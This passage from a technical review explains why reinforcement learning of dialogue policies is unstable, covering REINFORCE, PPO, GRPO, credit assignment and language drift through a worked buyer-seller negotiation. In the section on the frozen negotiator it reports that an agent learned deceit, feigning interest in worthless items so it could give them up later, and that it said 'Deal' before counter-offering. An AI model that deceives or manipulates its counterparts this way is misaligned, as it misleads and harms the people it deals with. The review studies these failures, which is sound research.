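# Unstable reinforcement learning for dialogue policies, and the use of prior knowledge to stabilise it

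## How a conversational agent is trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that grades the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that came before a high number. In a conversational agent, the dialogue policy learns this way. The policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each thing the agent could say or do next, given the conversation so far. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent is the learner and the user is the environment it learns from.

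The alternative is supervised learning, where the network learns from transcripts of human conversations to predict what the human said next. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) tried this on negotiation. They paid crowd workers to divide books, hats and balls over text chat, gave each worker private point values for the items, and trained a network on the resulting 5,808 dialogues. The network wrote fluent messages but bargained poorly, because it was too willing to compromise. Its training had not depended on how many points it won, so they trained it further by reinforcement learning, with the points as the reward. Their results already show several problems that the field still faces.

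### A dialogue as a sequence of decisions

At each turn, the agent is in some state and picks an action. The other speaker, who may be a person, a simulated user, or another trained agent, then replies, which puts the agent in a new state. When the conversation ends, the agent receives a reward. Formally, this is a Markov decision process, which assumes that the state contains everything relevant to choosing the next action.

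The state has two parts, the history of the conversation and the agent's private information. For Lewis and colleagues, the private part was six integers, the count and value of each type of item. The state omits the counterpart's private information, which is a large gap in a negotiation. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines each party as having background information, such as its preferences, that the others may be unable to see.

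The designer of a dialogue system chooses how much of the dialogue history to keep in the state. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2000) describes NJFun, a telephone system that helped callers find things to do in New Jersey. The researchers had only 311 training dialogues, so they reduced the history to seven features with 62 possible combinations, knowingly discarding details that might have helped. A modern language model takes the whole transcript as input, which preserves every detail but means that the same state almost never occurs twice.

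Designers can define an action at three levels:

- A dialogue act is an abstract move such as "offer 34" or "confirm the location", which a template or a second model then puts into words. NJFun worked at this level. In 42 of its states it had two options, for instance an open question or a restrictive one, and that alone allows 2^42 different policies.
- An utterance is a complete message, treated as one choice.
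- A token is a word or a piece of a word, so that a message is a long string of choices. Lewis and colleagues trained at this level.

The level at which actions are defined, utterances or words, determines how many decisions share one reward. The human dialogues in *Deal or No Deal?* averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words, so each speaker made about three decisions at the utterance level, or 25 at the word level, and received a single score at the end. Some methods, such as ArCHer, use two levels at once. *Thinking by Doing* (2025) describes ArCHer as separating a high-level policy from a low-level one to learn from fewer samples.

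*Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) notes that feedback usually arrives only at the end of the dialogue, which makes learning inefficient. In NJFun, for example, the reward was 0 at every step until the last, then +1 if the system had searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's task, and −1 otherwise. Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given point onward. A discount factor often reduces the weight of an action for every step between it and the reward. Lewis and colleagues used 0.95 per token, so a word 20 tokens before the end counted for about 36 per cent as much as the last word.

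### A buyer and a seller

A small example will do for most of what follows. A buyer has a budget of 50 and faces a seller whose cost is 30. Neither knows the other's number. (Negotiation theory calls these numbers reservation prices.) Any price between them leaves both better off than no deal, and there are 20 units to share. The buyer's reward is the share of the 20 that it keeps:

$$R = \frac{50 - \text{price}}{20}, \qquad R = 0 \text{ without a deal.}$$

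A price of 38 gives a reward of 0.6, and a price of 44 gives 0.3. The designers need both numbers to compute the reward, but the buyer's policy receives only the buyer's budget and the messages. Research datasets have a similar setup. An earlier version of *Let's Negotiate!* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes CraigslistBargain, in which a buyer and a seller chat about an item with a public listing price and the buyer has a private target price.

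### What one update does

The oldest policy-gradient method still in common use is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. For a dialogue with one reward at the end, the estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat g = (R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $R$ is the reward, and $b$ is the baseline. Each term in the sum is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable. The training program adds these directions, multiplies the sum by $R - b$, and takes a small step in the resulting direction. If the reward is above the baseline, every action the agent took in the dialogue becomes more likely, and if it is below, every action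 becomes less likely, including the greeting. The counterpart's words are not actions of the policy, so they contribute no terms.

Williams proved that, on average, such updates point in a direction that raises expected reward. The choice of baseline matters a great deal in practice, but the theorem holds for any baseline that does not depend on the chosen action, because the baseline's contribution averages to zero over the policy's choices.

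The simplest possible buyer chooses only between a low and a high opening offer, using a single weight that initially gives each a probability of 0.5. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, and the buyer opens low and closes at 38. With no baseline, the update raises the probability of opening low from 0.500 to 0.537. Closing at 44 would still have raised it, to 0.519. No reward is negative as long as the buyer stays within its budget, so every deal reinforces the actions that led to it, and learning depends on good deals reinforcing their actions slightly more than poor ones do. With a baseline of 0.5, standing in for the recent average reward, closing at 38 raises the probability from 0.500 to 0.506, while closing at 44 lowers it to 0.488.

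The difference $R - b$ is a simple estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action or a whole dialogue did than a reference value. Lewis and colleagues used a running average of past rewards as their baseline. Williams had no theory for choosing a baseline, but reported that an adaptive one can greatly speed up learning. He also found that with non-negative rewards and no baseline, a learner could stop exploring before it reached even a local optimum.

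### Limiting the size of the step: PPO

REINFORCE uses each batch of dialogues for one step. Dialogues are expensive to generate, so it is tempting to take several steps on the same batch, but after the first step the batch comes from a policy that no longer exists. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated steps of this kind often cause destructively large changes. Their method, PPO, tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one,

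$$\rho_t = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(a_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(a_t)},$$

and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy offered 34 with probability 0.10. If that offer has a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, there is nothing more to gain below 0.08. The minimum leaves the pressure on when an update has moved an action the wrong way, so the next step can correct it. Clipping removes the incentive to go further but does not forbid it: all actions share the same parameters, and an update meant for one can still drag another past the limit.

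Schulman and colleagues compared the variants on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and penalties on the distance between the old and new policies scored between 0.62 and 0.74. With no limit, the average was −0.39, worse than a random policy, though one task alone made it negative. The result is good evidence that unlimited reuse of a batch can wreck a policy. Because the experiments used small networks to control simulated robots, they are weak evidence about how much clipping helps a language model in conversation.

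### Comparing dialogues with each other: GRPO

PPO normally takes its baseline from a value function, a second network that predicts the reward from the current state. With language models that network is about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token earns a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which drops it. The policy produces a group of answers to the same question (64 in that work), and the advantage of answer $i$ is

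$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in the answer receives this same number. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and adds a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a frozen earlier model. Four rollouts (complete dialogues generated for training) of the buyer might come out like this:

| Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Deal at 38 | 0.6 | 1.27 |
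| Deal at 42 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Deal at 44 | 0.3 | −0.12 |
| No deal | 0 | −1.50 |

The deal at 44 counts slightly against the policy even though it beat walking away, because the group average was 0.325.

Dividing by the standard deviation has odd effects when the prices in a group are equal or nearly equal. If all four dialogues end at 44, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about price from the group. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. If three dialogues end at 44 and one at 43.80, that one gets an advantage of about 1.73, more than the deal at 38 got above, although its price is better by only a hundredth of the available surplus. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias towards groups with little variation, and a proposal to drop the division. Dropping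 it puts less weight on hard questions where only a few answers were right, and those may be the ones worth learning from.

Dialogue adds a further difficulty. When the policy negotiates four times from the same starting point, some of the difference in reward comes from what the seller happened to say, whereas answers to one mathematics question differ only in what the policy wrote.

### From telephone menus to language models

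*A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, 2000) helped to set up the framework by treating dialogue design as an optimisation problem over states, actions and costs. NJFun tested the idea with real callers the same year, but working with real callers is slow and expensive. By 2006, when Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues published *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning of dialogue management*, simulated users had become a research area of their own. Zhan and colleagues trace reinforcement learning for negotiation dialogue to English and Heeman (2005), who trained each side's policy separately, and the training of several agents together to Georgila and colleagues (2014). In 2017 Lewis and colleagues made the choice of each word a decision. Since then large language models have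 become the policy, and tasks have grown to include many turns with tools, websites and other agents. Most recent reports of instability come from these longer tasks, where the other party is more often a search engine or a simulated shop than a person. *RTPO* (2026), for example, starts from the observation that models which improve on short workflows often get worse as the number of turns grows.

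### What people mean by "instability"

The word covers several different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes instability means that results depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the initial conditions and random choices in a run. Two buyers trained with identical settings but different seeds might average 0.6 and 0.2. *T$^2$PO* (2026) shows that leading multi-turn methods are sensitive to the environment's seed. A single run is not enough to rule out this sensitivity.

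Collapse is a breakdown within one training run. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that search and write reports, lists the usual signs: reward that falls gradually or abruptly, invalid responses, a sharp loss of variety in the output, and exploding gradients. It adds that PPO and GRPO are stable on single-turn tasks but often become unstable over many turns. *Turn-PPO* (2025) found abrupt collapses under GRPO in both tasks it tested.

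When both speakers learn, their policies can oscillate. In a negotiation, for example, the buyer learns to open low, the seller learns to refuse low openings, the buyer raises its offers, the seller becomes less strict, and the cycle starts again. This can continue indefinitely without either policy breaking down.

Language drift occurs when an agent's wording moves away from ordinary human language while its reward holds steady or rises. Lewis and colleagues saw this when they updated both negotiators, so they froze one and added a supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. After this training, the model still predicted human messages slightly less well than before (perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.86; lower is better). The researchers point out that this may reflect a different strategy rather than worse English.

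A policy can train well and then fail with a new partner. Reinforcement learning raised the average score of Lewis and colleagues' negotiator from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10 against the frozen model it had practised with. Against people, the score fell from 4.7 to 4.3, a drop that the training curve alone would not have shown. The negotiator scored slightly higher than before in the deals it closed (6.4, up from 6.2), but it closed a deal in only 67.3 per cent of conversations, down from 76.5. The paper's claim that reinforcement learning beat supervised training in negotiations with humans therefore holds for completed deals but not for the average over all conversations.

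A policy can also converge smoothly on the wrong behaviour, which is a different fault from instability. Williams discusses a two-action learner that is certain to settle on one action and has some chance of settling on the worse one, even though its average update always favours the better one. A buyer that meets a few stubborn sellers early on may give up low openings for good. Its reward curve would then be flat, with little noise, but the buyer would never collect the evidence that would change its policy.

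Training can also converge smoothly on a poor policy when the reward omits something the designers wanted. In Singh and colleagues' test of NJFun, the learned policy raised task completion from 52 to 64 per cent, just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.059). Callers' ratings of the system did not change significantly on any of the five questions the researchers compared, including whether they would use it again.

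## Noisy gradients, delayed rewards and collapse

A policy can fail to learn even when the reward measures exactly what the designers want and the other speaker always behaves the same way. Each update is based on a small sample of dialogues, and the agent receives a single reward for all its choices in a dialogue.

### How many dialogues it takes to compare two openings

Take the buyer with a budget of 50 again, facing a seller whose cost is 30. Suppose a low opening offer leads to a deal one time in five, at a price of 32, for a reward of 0.9. A high opening leads to a deal nine times in ten, at 44, for a reward of 0.3. The average reward is 0.18 for the low opening and 0.27 for the high one, so the buyer should open high.

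The policy begins by choosing each opening half the time. Its only weight, $\theta$, is the log-odds of opening low. If $p$ is the probability of opening low, the true gradient of the expected reward $J$ is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(0.18 - 0.27) = 0.25 \times (-0.09) = -0.0225.$$

The training program never sees the averages 0.18 and 0.27. It sees single dialogues, and REINFORCE without a baseline turns each one into an estimate of half the reward, with a plus sign if the buyer opened low and a minus sign if it opened high:

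| Dialogue | Probability | Estimate of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Low opening, deal | 0.10 | +0.45 |
| Low opening, no deal | 0.40 | 0 |
| High opening, deal | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| High opening, no deal | 0.05 | 0 |

These estimates average −0.0225, but the one largest in magnitude has the wrong sign. Their standard deviation is about 0.17, nearly eight times the magnitude of that average. Averaging over $n$ dialogues divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so the buyer needs about 236 dialogues before the true gradient lies two standard errors from zero. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.225 as a baseline reduces this to 136, and no other constant baseline does better here. Even then, the average over a batch of 32 dialogues has the wrong sign roughly one time in six.

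Most of the noise in the reward comes from the seller's decision to accept or refuse after the buyer has opened. That decision accounts for about 97 per cent of the variance, and the buyer's choice of opening accounts for the other 3 per cent.

The noise also affects choices that have no effect on the outcome. If the buyer picks at random between two greetings, the true gradient for that choice is zero, yet each dialogue still moves the greeting's weight up or down by half the reward. A policy that chooses each word makes dozens of such choices in a dialogue, and most of any one update can be noise from them.

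### When the dialogues in a group agree

A GRPO group with identical rewards gives the policy no learning signal, and such groups can be common. If the buyer always opens low, all the dialogues in a group of four fail with probability $0.8^4$, or 41 per cent. Groups of 16 reduce that to 3 per cent but require four times as many dialogues. If the buyer always opens high and closes at 44, all four dialogues succeed in 66 per cent of groups. Groups with differing rewards can therefore become rarer as a policy improves.

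*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) dropped the starting points whose rollouts earned the most similar rewards. One of its tasks was FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a slippery grid and often slides sideways. Under PPO, dropping a quarter of the rollouts extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and dropping half prevented collapse. The filtering helped GRPO less.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, explains why groups of dialogues with no variation in reward can do harm. Besides the reward, the training objective usually contains a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which favours varied output. The study sorted prompts by the variance of their rewards and measured how much each term contributed to the gradient. The reward's contribution shrank as the variance fell, while that of the penalty and bonus stayed the same size. When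 every dialogue in a group earns the same reward, only the penalty and bonus change the policy, and they do so regardless of the task.

They then trained four models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, using a different quarter of the prompts for each. The quarter with the most varied rewards produced 21.1 per cent success, the next 19.5, and the remaining two 10.7 and 11.0. Filtering out prompts with low reward variance raised the average over four tasks by 0.8 to 6.9 points in all nine settings that covered the four, although GRPO's score on FrozenLake fell from 70.9 to 67.9. In one comparison, more varied training data did as well as the filter. With the same budget of 128 attempts on Sokoban, training on 128 puzzles tried once each reached 23.6 per cent without the filter, and training on 8 puzzles tried 16 times each reached the same figure with it.

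Near-ties cause the opposite problem, as with the deal at 43.80 earlier. In any group of four rollouts with three equal rewards and one higher reward, the best rollout gets an advantage of about 1.73, whether the rewards are 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.32 or 0, 0, 0 and 1. The update therefore reinforces lowering the price by 0.4 as strongly as closing the only deal in the group. If a language model grades the dialogues and its scores vary randomly by 0.02, that noise affects the policy as strongly as a real difference in quality would.

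High reward variance does not guarantee a useful comparison either. Four low opening offers might earn 0, 0, 0 and 0.9 because one seller happened to accept, and the update would then reinforce whatever wording that dialogue contained. *RAGEN-2* tested this by making FrozenLake more random. The filter helped while up to half of the movement was random, but its advantage disappeared at 80 to 100 per cent.

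### Which turn earned the reward

A dialogue's advantage mixes the quality of a message with luck and with everything that happened before it. *RTPO* separates these parts. Let $V$ be the expected reward just before the agent sends a message, $Q$ the expected reward just after it, and $\bar R$ the average reward over all dialogues. Then

$$R - \bar R = \underbrace{(R - Q)}_{\text{later luck}} + \underbrace{(Q - V)}_{\text{this message}} + \underbrace{(V - \bar R)}_{\text{earlier events}}.$$

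Suppose the buyer opens low and gets the deal. The dialogue's advantage is 0.9 − 0.225 = 0.675, of which the opening contributed 0.18 − 0.225 = −0.045 and later luck contributed 0.72. The update therefore makes a poor opening more likely. If the buyer then writes that it will collect the item tomorrow, the update reinforces that sentence by the same amount, even though the deal was already certain and the whole advantage came from earlier events.

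PPO's value function, often called the critic, offers a way to separate these contributions. For each step it computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

the immediate reward plus the change in predicted value. A method called generalised advantage estimation then adds the later $\delta$ terms, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step. Suppose the seller asks for a moment to think, then accepts. With $\lambda = 0$, no discount and an accurate critic, the opening gets −0.045 and the next turn gets 0.72. With $\lambda = 1$, the opening gets the full 0.675 again. Lower values of $\lambda$ keep out later luck, but make the policy depend more on a critic that may be wrong.

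*Turn-PPO* compares a critic that works token by token with one that works turn by turn. A trajectory may contain thousands of tokens, and even with a discount of 0.99 per token, a reward 1,000 tokens away shrinks to 0.00004 of its value. The token-level version therefore had to keep both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1. The same discount applied per turn leaves 95 per cent of a reward five turns away, and the turn-level version worked best with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$.

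The experiments used Sokoban and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches for a product that fits a request and buys it. GRPO crashed in three of the five combinations of task and model. The researchers concentrated on the one that crashed most often, Qwen3-1.7B (a small language model) writing long reasoning in WebShop, and tried three repairs:

- They stopped dividing by the standard deviation, which did not help. The spread of rewards during training also gave little sign that loss of variety was the main cause.
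- They removed the KL penalty. This had almost no effect and did not prevent the crash.
- They used more distinct questions with fewer attempts at each, keeping the total number of attempts fixed. Training lasted a little longer, then crashed anyway.

They concluded that GRPO's noisy advantages, applied equally to every turn, led it to overtrain on the easier turns. The average rewards are consistent with a benefit from a critic:

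| Task and model | GRPO | PPO per token | PPO per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Ordinary token-level PPO prevented every crash. Moving the critic to the turn level improved results a good deal on Sokoban but by only 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop, which is hard to interpret without the spread across seeds. On WebShop, switching off Qwen3's reasoning helped far more than any change of algorithm, and GRPO was then stable at 0.78. PPO's critic needed a learning rate five to ten times the policy's, and small changes to either rate could make training fail.

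*RTPO* avoids a critic by branching the interaction. It restores the situation just before a chosen turn, generates several alternative responses, and runs each one to the end. All the alternatives share the same past, so earlier events cancel out of the comparison. Chance events after the turn still add noise, but this noise averages to zero. To isolate the effect of credit assignment, the researchers gave every method the full interaction history on four sets of mathematics problems. *RTPO*'s credit assignment averaged 79.13 per cent, against 78.15 for the next-best method. It led on three sets and trailed by 6.7 points on the fourth, a difference of two problems out of 30. These results are weak evidence that better credit assignment made much difference on its own.

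### Old dialogues and shifting probabilities

*RAGEN* compared policies trained on fresh rollouts for every update with policies that reused each batch for five or ten updates. The policies trained on fresh rollouts learned faster and did better on related puzzles.

Dialogues can also become outdated before the training program uses them. Many systems generate dialogues in parallel and start updating the policy as soon as the short ones finish. The long ones then come partly or wholly from an older policy than the one being updated. In a negotiation, the long dialogues would often be those with the hardest bargaining, so the policy would learn about hard bargaining from its oldest data.

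Clipping each token's probability ratio separately, as PPO and GRPO do, can miss large changes in a whole message. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1 per cent more probable, none reaches the clipping limit, yet the message becomes 145 times as probable. The exact correction for data from an older policy is the product of all the ratios, but its variance grows so fast with length that *RTPO* rejects it as impractical. *Turn-PPO* computes and clips one ratio for each response. It reports much more frequent clipping, and counts this as an advantage because it stops updates on turns where the policy has moved too far.

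The ratio can be wrong even without an update. To save memory, some systems shorten the history while the agent acts but use the full history during training, so the two probabilities in the ratio come from different inputs. *RTPO* measured this error as an average ratio, which should be 1 when the inputs match. Under GRPO, the average began at 0.89 on mathematics and about 0.80 on questions that required web search. *RTPO* stores the exact context the agent saw and reuses it in training, and its ratio stayed at 1.0.

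The method then updates the turns from last to first, generating new continuations with the updated policy each time. Compared with reusing old continuations, generating new ones raised the number of correct answers from 24 to 30 out of 103 on one benchmark, from 8 to 15 out of 100 on another, and from 12 to 19 out of 200 on a third. On the largest benchmark, with 2,096 questions, the number fell from 261 to 254. The gains are six or seven questions each, so the experiments need repeating.

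With all the changes, Qwen3-8B averaged 61.66 per cent over eight benchmarks, compared with 53.71 per cent with GRPO and 57.68 per cent with SeeUPO, a method that updates turn by turn. The lead over GRPO is about eight percentage points. The paper reports it as a 21.50 per cent improvement, which is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the untrained model.

In *RTPO*'s main experiment, its method averaged about 53 per cent on the four mathematics sets from the credit test, and SeeUPO averaged about 49. In another experiment, where the agent could see the full history, they reached 79 and 76. The researchers attribute the higher scores to the full history. If they are right, what the agent could see mattered much more than how the training program divided the credit.

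### Loss of entropy and the echo trap

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. It is highest when all actions are equally likely, and zero when one action is certain. Some loss of entropy is normal during learning, since a buyer that has found a good opening should use it more, but the policy can narrow too early. If the buyer comes by chance to open low 99 times in 100, the gradient towards the high opening is only a twenty-fifth of what it was at the start. Even with the mean reward as its baseline, the buyer then needs about 850 dialogues to detect the mistake, instead of 136.

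*RAGEN* describes one form of narrowing in language models, which it calls the echo trap. In one of its tasks, models chose between an option that always gives a reward of 0.15 and one that gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The risky option is better on average. Models wrote out their reasoning before choosing. This reasoning was varied early in training but later settled into the same fixed phrases.

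The training procedure can itself reduce the variety of a model's answers. When an answer earns a high reward, training reinforces every word in it equally, including phrases that did not contribute to the reward. Those phrases then appear in more of the next rollouts, where further rewards reinforce them again. Because the model trains on its own output, no outside data restores the variety.

The researchers looked for warning signs of collapse in runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Under PPO on FrozenLake, the spread of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, while performance was still near its best, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On Sokoban, the spread and the average fell together near step 10, so the spread gave no warning. Sudden jumps in gradient size came later, and runs rarely recovered after one. Runs on WebShop did not collapse, which the researchers attributed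 to the model's existing skill with language and its high initial reward.

The reasoning also shrank from 307 to 90 tokens on Sokoban. This may not have hurt performance, since a model trained to act without reasoning did about as well on the puzzle (20.7 per cent, against 21.5 with reasoning) and better on a version with new symbols.

Entropy can also stay high while the reasoning becomes useless. A buyer might explain its next offer in 20 different ways and ignore the seller's last message in all of them. *RAGEN-2* calls this template collapse, and detects it by computing how probable each piece of reasoning would have been under every other prompt in the batch. Reasoning that responds to its own prompt should be most probable under that prompt. Across runs with different settings, one version of this measure correlated with task success at 0.39, while the entropy measures correlated slightly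 negatively. The measure is therefore a more useful warning than entropy, but it is still far from precise.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *T²PO*, attribute instability to wasted exploration, which they call hesitation. The model keeps reasoning after it has stopped adding information, then repeats failed attempts in later turns. Their method measures the model's uncertainty about each next token. Once that uncertainty has almost stopped changing over a window of recent tokens, the method ends the reasoning and makes the model act. After each turn, it compares the turn's overall uncertainty with the previous turn's. If the two are nearly the same, it discards the new turn and generates another, up to a fixed number of tries.

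With a model of 4 billion parameters and three environment seeds, the method reached a success rate of 81.64 per cent on WebShop, with a spread of 0.39. The strongest comparison method reached 74.02, with a spread of 8.18. It combined GiGPO, which adds comparisons between actions taken from identical states, with a rule for discarding groups where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. GRPO reached 68.56 and PPO 61.93, whereas PPO outperformed GRPO in *Turn-PPO*. The models and set-ups differ, so neither algorithm is the safer choice everywhere.

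The tests of individual parts are harder to interpret. Removing an initial round of supervised training lowered success the most, to 61.32. Without the rule for repeating turns, the method scored 63.67, below the 73.83 of plain GiGPO, which has neither of the new controls. Replacing the uncertainty signal with a fixed limit on reasoning length gave a score of 79.21. *T²PO* was clearly steadier than its rivals, but the fixed limit achieved most of the improvement in success.

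### From puzzles and shops to conversation

The arithmetic of noisy gradients and group averages applies to any task with one reward at the end, including conversation, but it is less certain that the remedies carry over. Of the seven tasks in *RAGEN-2*, only FrozenLake has random outcomes, and conversation resembles it because the same message can get different replies. On FrozenLake, filtering made GRPO worse. *RAGEN* also found GRPO more stable than PPO on this task, probably because the randomness made it hard for the critic to predict values. A critic that works well in a deterministic puzzle may therefore do less well with a seller whose response to the same offer varies.

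Some of the methods also depend on features that conversation lacks. GiGPO requires the same state to occur more than once, which rarely happens in free dialogue. *RTPO* requires going back to an earlier turn and trying something else, which is easy with a simulated seller but impossible with a person. *T²PO* treats a turn that resembles the previous one as a failure to make progress, but a buyer who repeats an offer of 34 may be holding firm for good reason.

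Recent work on training conversational agents has started to address the same problems. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) generates 32 dialogues of up to seven rounds from each starting point and gives a reward only at the end. It is rare for all 32 to fail when each has a 0.2 chance of success, but at 0.02 this happens about half the time. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) uses real conversations that average 8.4 turns, and describes ordinary GRPO as biased towards the short term, which limits it in long dialogues.

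Several groups have moved part of the reward from the end of the dialogue to individual turns. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trains a caregiver agent with a simulated patient. It computes an advantage for each turn from changes in the patient's resistance and distress, and a separate advantage for the whole dialogue from progress on the task, the patient's overall state and the caregiver's manner. It normalises the two before combining them, so that neither dominates merely because its scores vary more.

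*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) trains a simulated user instead of the agent. It scores every turn but normalises these scores with the mean and standard deviation of the dialogue averages, so the turn advantages in each dialogue average to the usual GRPO advantage. GRPO's problem with near-ties between dialogues therefore remains and can get worse. If four dialogues average 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.32, a single turn with a score of 0.5 gets an advantage of about 22.

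*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) comes closest to testing credit assignment alone in conversation. It compares two methods, each run with three seeds, that start from the same model after supervised training on 1,580 example interactions. Both use the same frozen user simulator, which produces a visible message and a private label for its strategy. One method gives every turn the same advantage. The other adds a signal drawn from the private labels, so that the user's immediate reaction can raise or lower the credit for the turn that provoked it. Because the methods are otherwise set up the same way, a difference in results would point to the added signal. Human customers supply no such label, so the signal is available only when training with a simulator.

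## When the other speaker changes, or never does

The buyer in the last section benefited from a seller that accepted a low opening offer one time in five throughout training. If the seller is also learning, that rate changes while the buyer is still measuring it. Freezing the seller's policy keeps the rate fixed, but the buyer then learns to deal with one particular seller and may do badly with everyone else.

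### Two learners

A low opening earns 0.9 when it works, and a high opening earns 0.27 on average. If the seller accepts low openings with probability $q$, and the buyer chooses each opening half the time, the buyer's gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = 0.25\,(0.9q - 0.27).$$

This is −0.0225 when $q$ is 0.2, zero at 0.3, and +0.0225 at 0.4. The seller earns 0.1 by selling at 32 and nothing by losing the sale, so if the buyer walks away after every refusal, the seller's updates push $q$ up. The buyer needed 136 dialogues to tell the two openings apart. If $q$ climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.4 over those dialogues, the gradient estimates average to about zero and the buyer learns nothing, although one opening was better at the start and the other at the end.

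Researchers call an environment that changes in this way non-stationary. Williams's theorem still holds for each update, but only for the seller as it is at that moment.

Laroche (2017), in *The Complex Negotiation Dialogue Game*, blamed non-stationarity for the mixed results of earlier reinforcement learning work in negotiation. Methods designed for several learners had also struggled to converge. One approach was guaranteed to converge, but only in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Negotiation usually isn't zero-sum, because both sides lose when there is no deal.

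In his own model of the game, each player has a parameter $\alpha$, the weight it gives to the other player's payoff. At $\alpha = 0$ the players are selfish, as in the running example. At $\alpha = 1$ the buyer and seller would each receive the whole surplus from any deal, so the price would not matter. At $\alpha = -1$ the game is zero-sum, and a buyer would prefer no deal to one that gave it less than half the surplus.

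### How one negotiator came to be frozen

Lewis and colleagues froze the learner's partner in their final experiments to limit language drift, so the learner practised with a fixed copy of the supervised model for all 4,086 simulated conversations. Laroche nevertheless listed their work among the studies troubled by a changing opponent.

Each player's items were worth 10 points in total, and some items had value to both players, so they could not both score 10. The learner gained points against the frozen partner largely by taking them from the partner, whose average score fell from 5.5 to 4.2. The pair still closed slightly more deals than before (89.9 per cent, up from 87.9), whereas people closed fewer, as the first section described.

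The researchers also tried planning. Before each message, the agent drafted ten candidates, simulated five continuations of each with its own model of the conversation, and sent the one with the best average score. Adding planning to reinforcement learning raised the score against the frozen partner to 8.3, and the agent reached a deal in 94.4 per cent of conversations. With people, the same agent averaged 4.6 and reached a deal in only 57.2 per cent. The best average with people, 5.2, came from planning with the supervised model, without reinforcement learning.

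The transcripts help explain the difference. The agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the frozen model than on people, who often chose to walk away with nothing rather than give in. The agent with both planning and reinforcement learning also opened some messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. In the human transcripts those words usually came near the end of a conversation, so the researchers suspect that the agent had learned to expect acceptance after them.

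The best-known result concerns deception. In one printed dialogue, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and one ball were worth nothing. The agent offered the ball in exchange for everything else. When the human refused, it gave up the books as well, kept the hats, and scored 10 out of 10. Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases of such feigned interest and call it learned deceit, but they give no count. They note that deceit requires a hypothesis about what the other party believes. However, a policy can learn, without representing anyone's beliefs, that asking for too much and then retreating raises its score.

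The same year, Laroche drew a more general conclusion from these results, that negotiation skill learned on simulated users transfers poorly to real ones, even when the simulated user has learned from human data.

### Why the wording drifts

The reward in a negotiation depends only on how the goods are divided, not on the words used. If a buyer and seller both learn that "ball ball" means an offer of 34, they can trade as profitably as in English. Such a code is harder to establish when one of them is trained on human dialogues and then frozen, because it can't learn the new meaning.

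Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put the intuition into a theorem. They define the drift of a model $\pi$ as

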